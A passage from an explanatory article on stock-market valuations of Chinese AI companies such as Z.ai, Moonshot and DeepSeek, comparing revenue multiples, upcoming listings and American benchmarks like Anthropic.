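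The best evidence of overpricing is that Z.ai's share price fell 76% between late June and mid-September while the company's revenue roughly tripled. In June, investors either expected even faster growth or were paying too much. DoNews gives the similar example of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker whose shares rose 629% at the opening of their first day of trading. Its market value then fell from a peak of 445 billion yuan to 170 billion in a little over 50 days.

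American companies may be overpriced as well. DoNews reports that the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, 93% less than the $2 trillion Anthropic was aiming for. New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profit over the past year to justify $2 trillion. At $150 billion, Anthropic would trade at about twice its October revenue. All the other companies would look hugely overpriced by that multiple.

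Growth can explain most of Moonshot's multiple and Z.ai's September multiple, if it continues for a few more months and margins improve. DeepSeek's investors must also believe something else, most likely that the company can start charging properly for its enormous usage. Overpricing seems the best explanation for Z.ai's peak in June.

### The next listings

Moonshot filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially, which let it begin the process before publishing its accounts. At Z.ai's mid-September multiple of 28 times revenue, Moonshot would need annualized revenue of about $1.8 billion to keep its $50 billion valuation. With annualized revenue of $1 billion, it would be worth $28 billion at the same multiple.

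DeepSeek has more time, and after its large private round in October it may not need to list quickly. It aims to list on the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology exchange, and could do so as early as the second quarter of 2027, according to Fortune. China Money Network reported in September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to arrange the listing and was about to appoint Yan Wentao, a partner at the venture firm GL Ventures, as chief financial officer.

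At 28 times revenue, DeepSeek would need $2.6 billion a year to justify a $74 billion valuation, more than two and a half times what it was reportedly earning at the end of September.

American share prices will probably influence what investors pay for both companies. Caixin Global (2026) wrote in May that the American AI boom was setting the benchmarks for Chinese valuations. Anthropic's shares traded well above their offer price in early December, which should help Moonshot, but they had been below it only days earlier.
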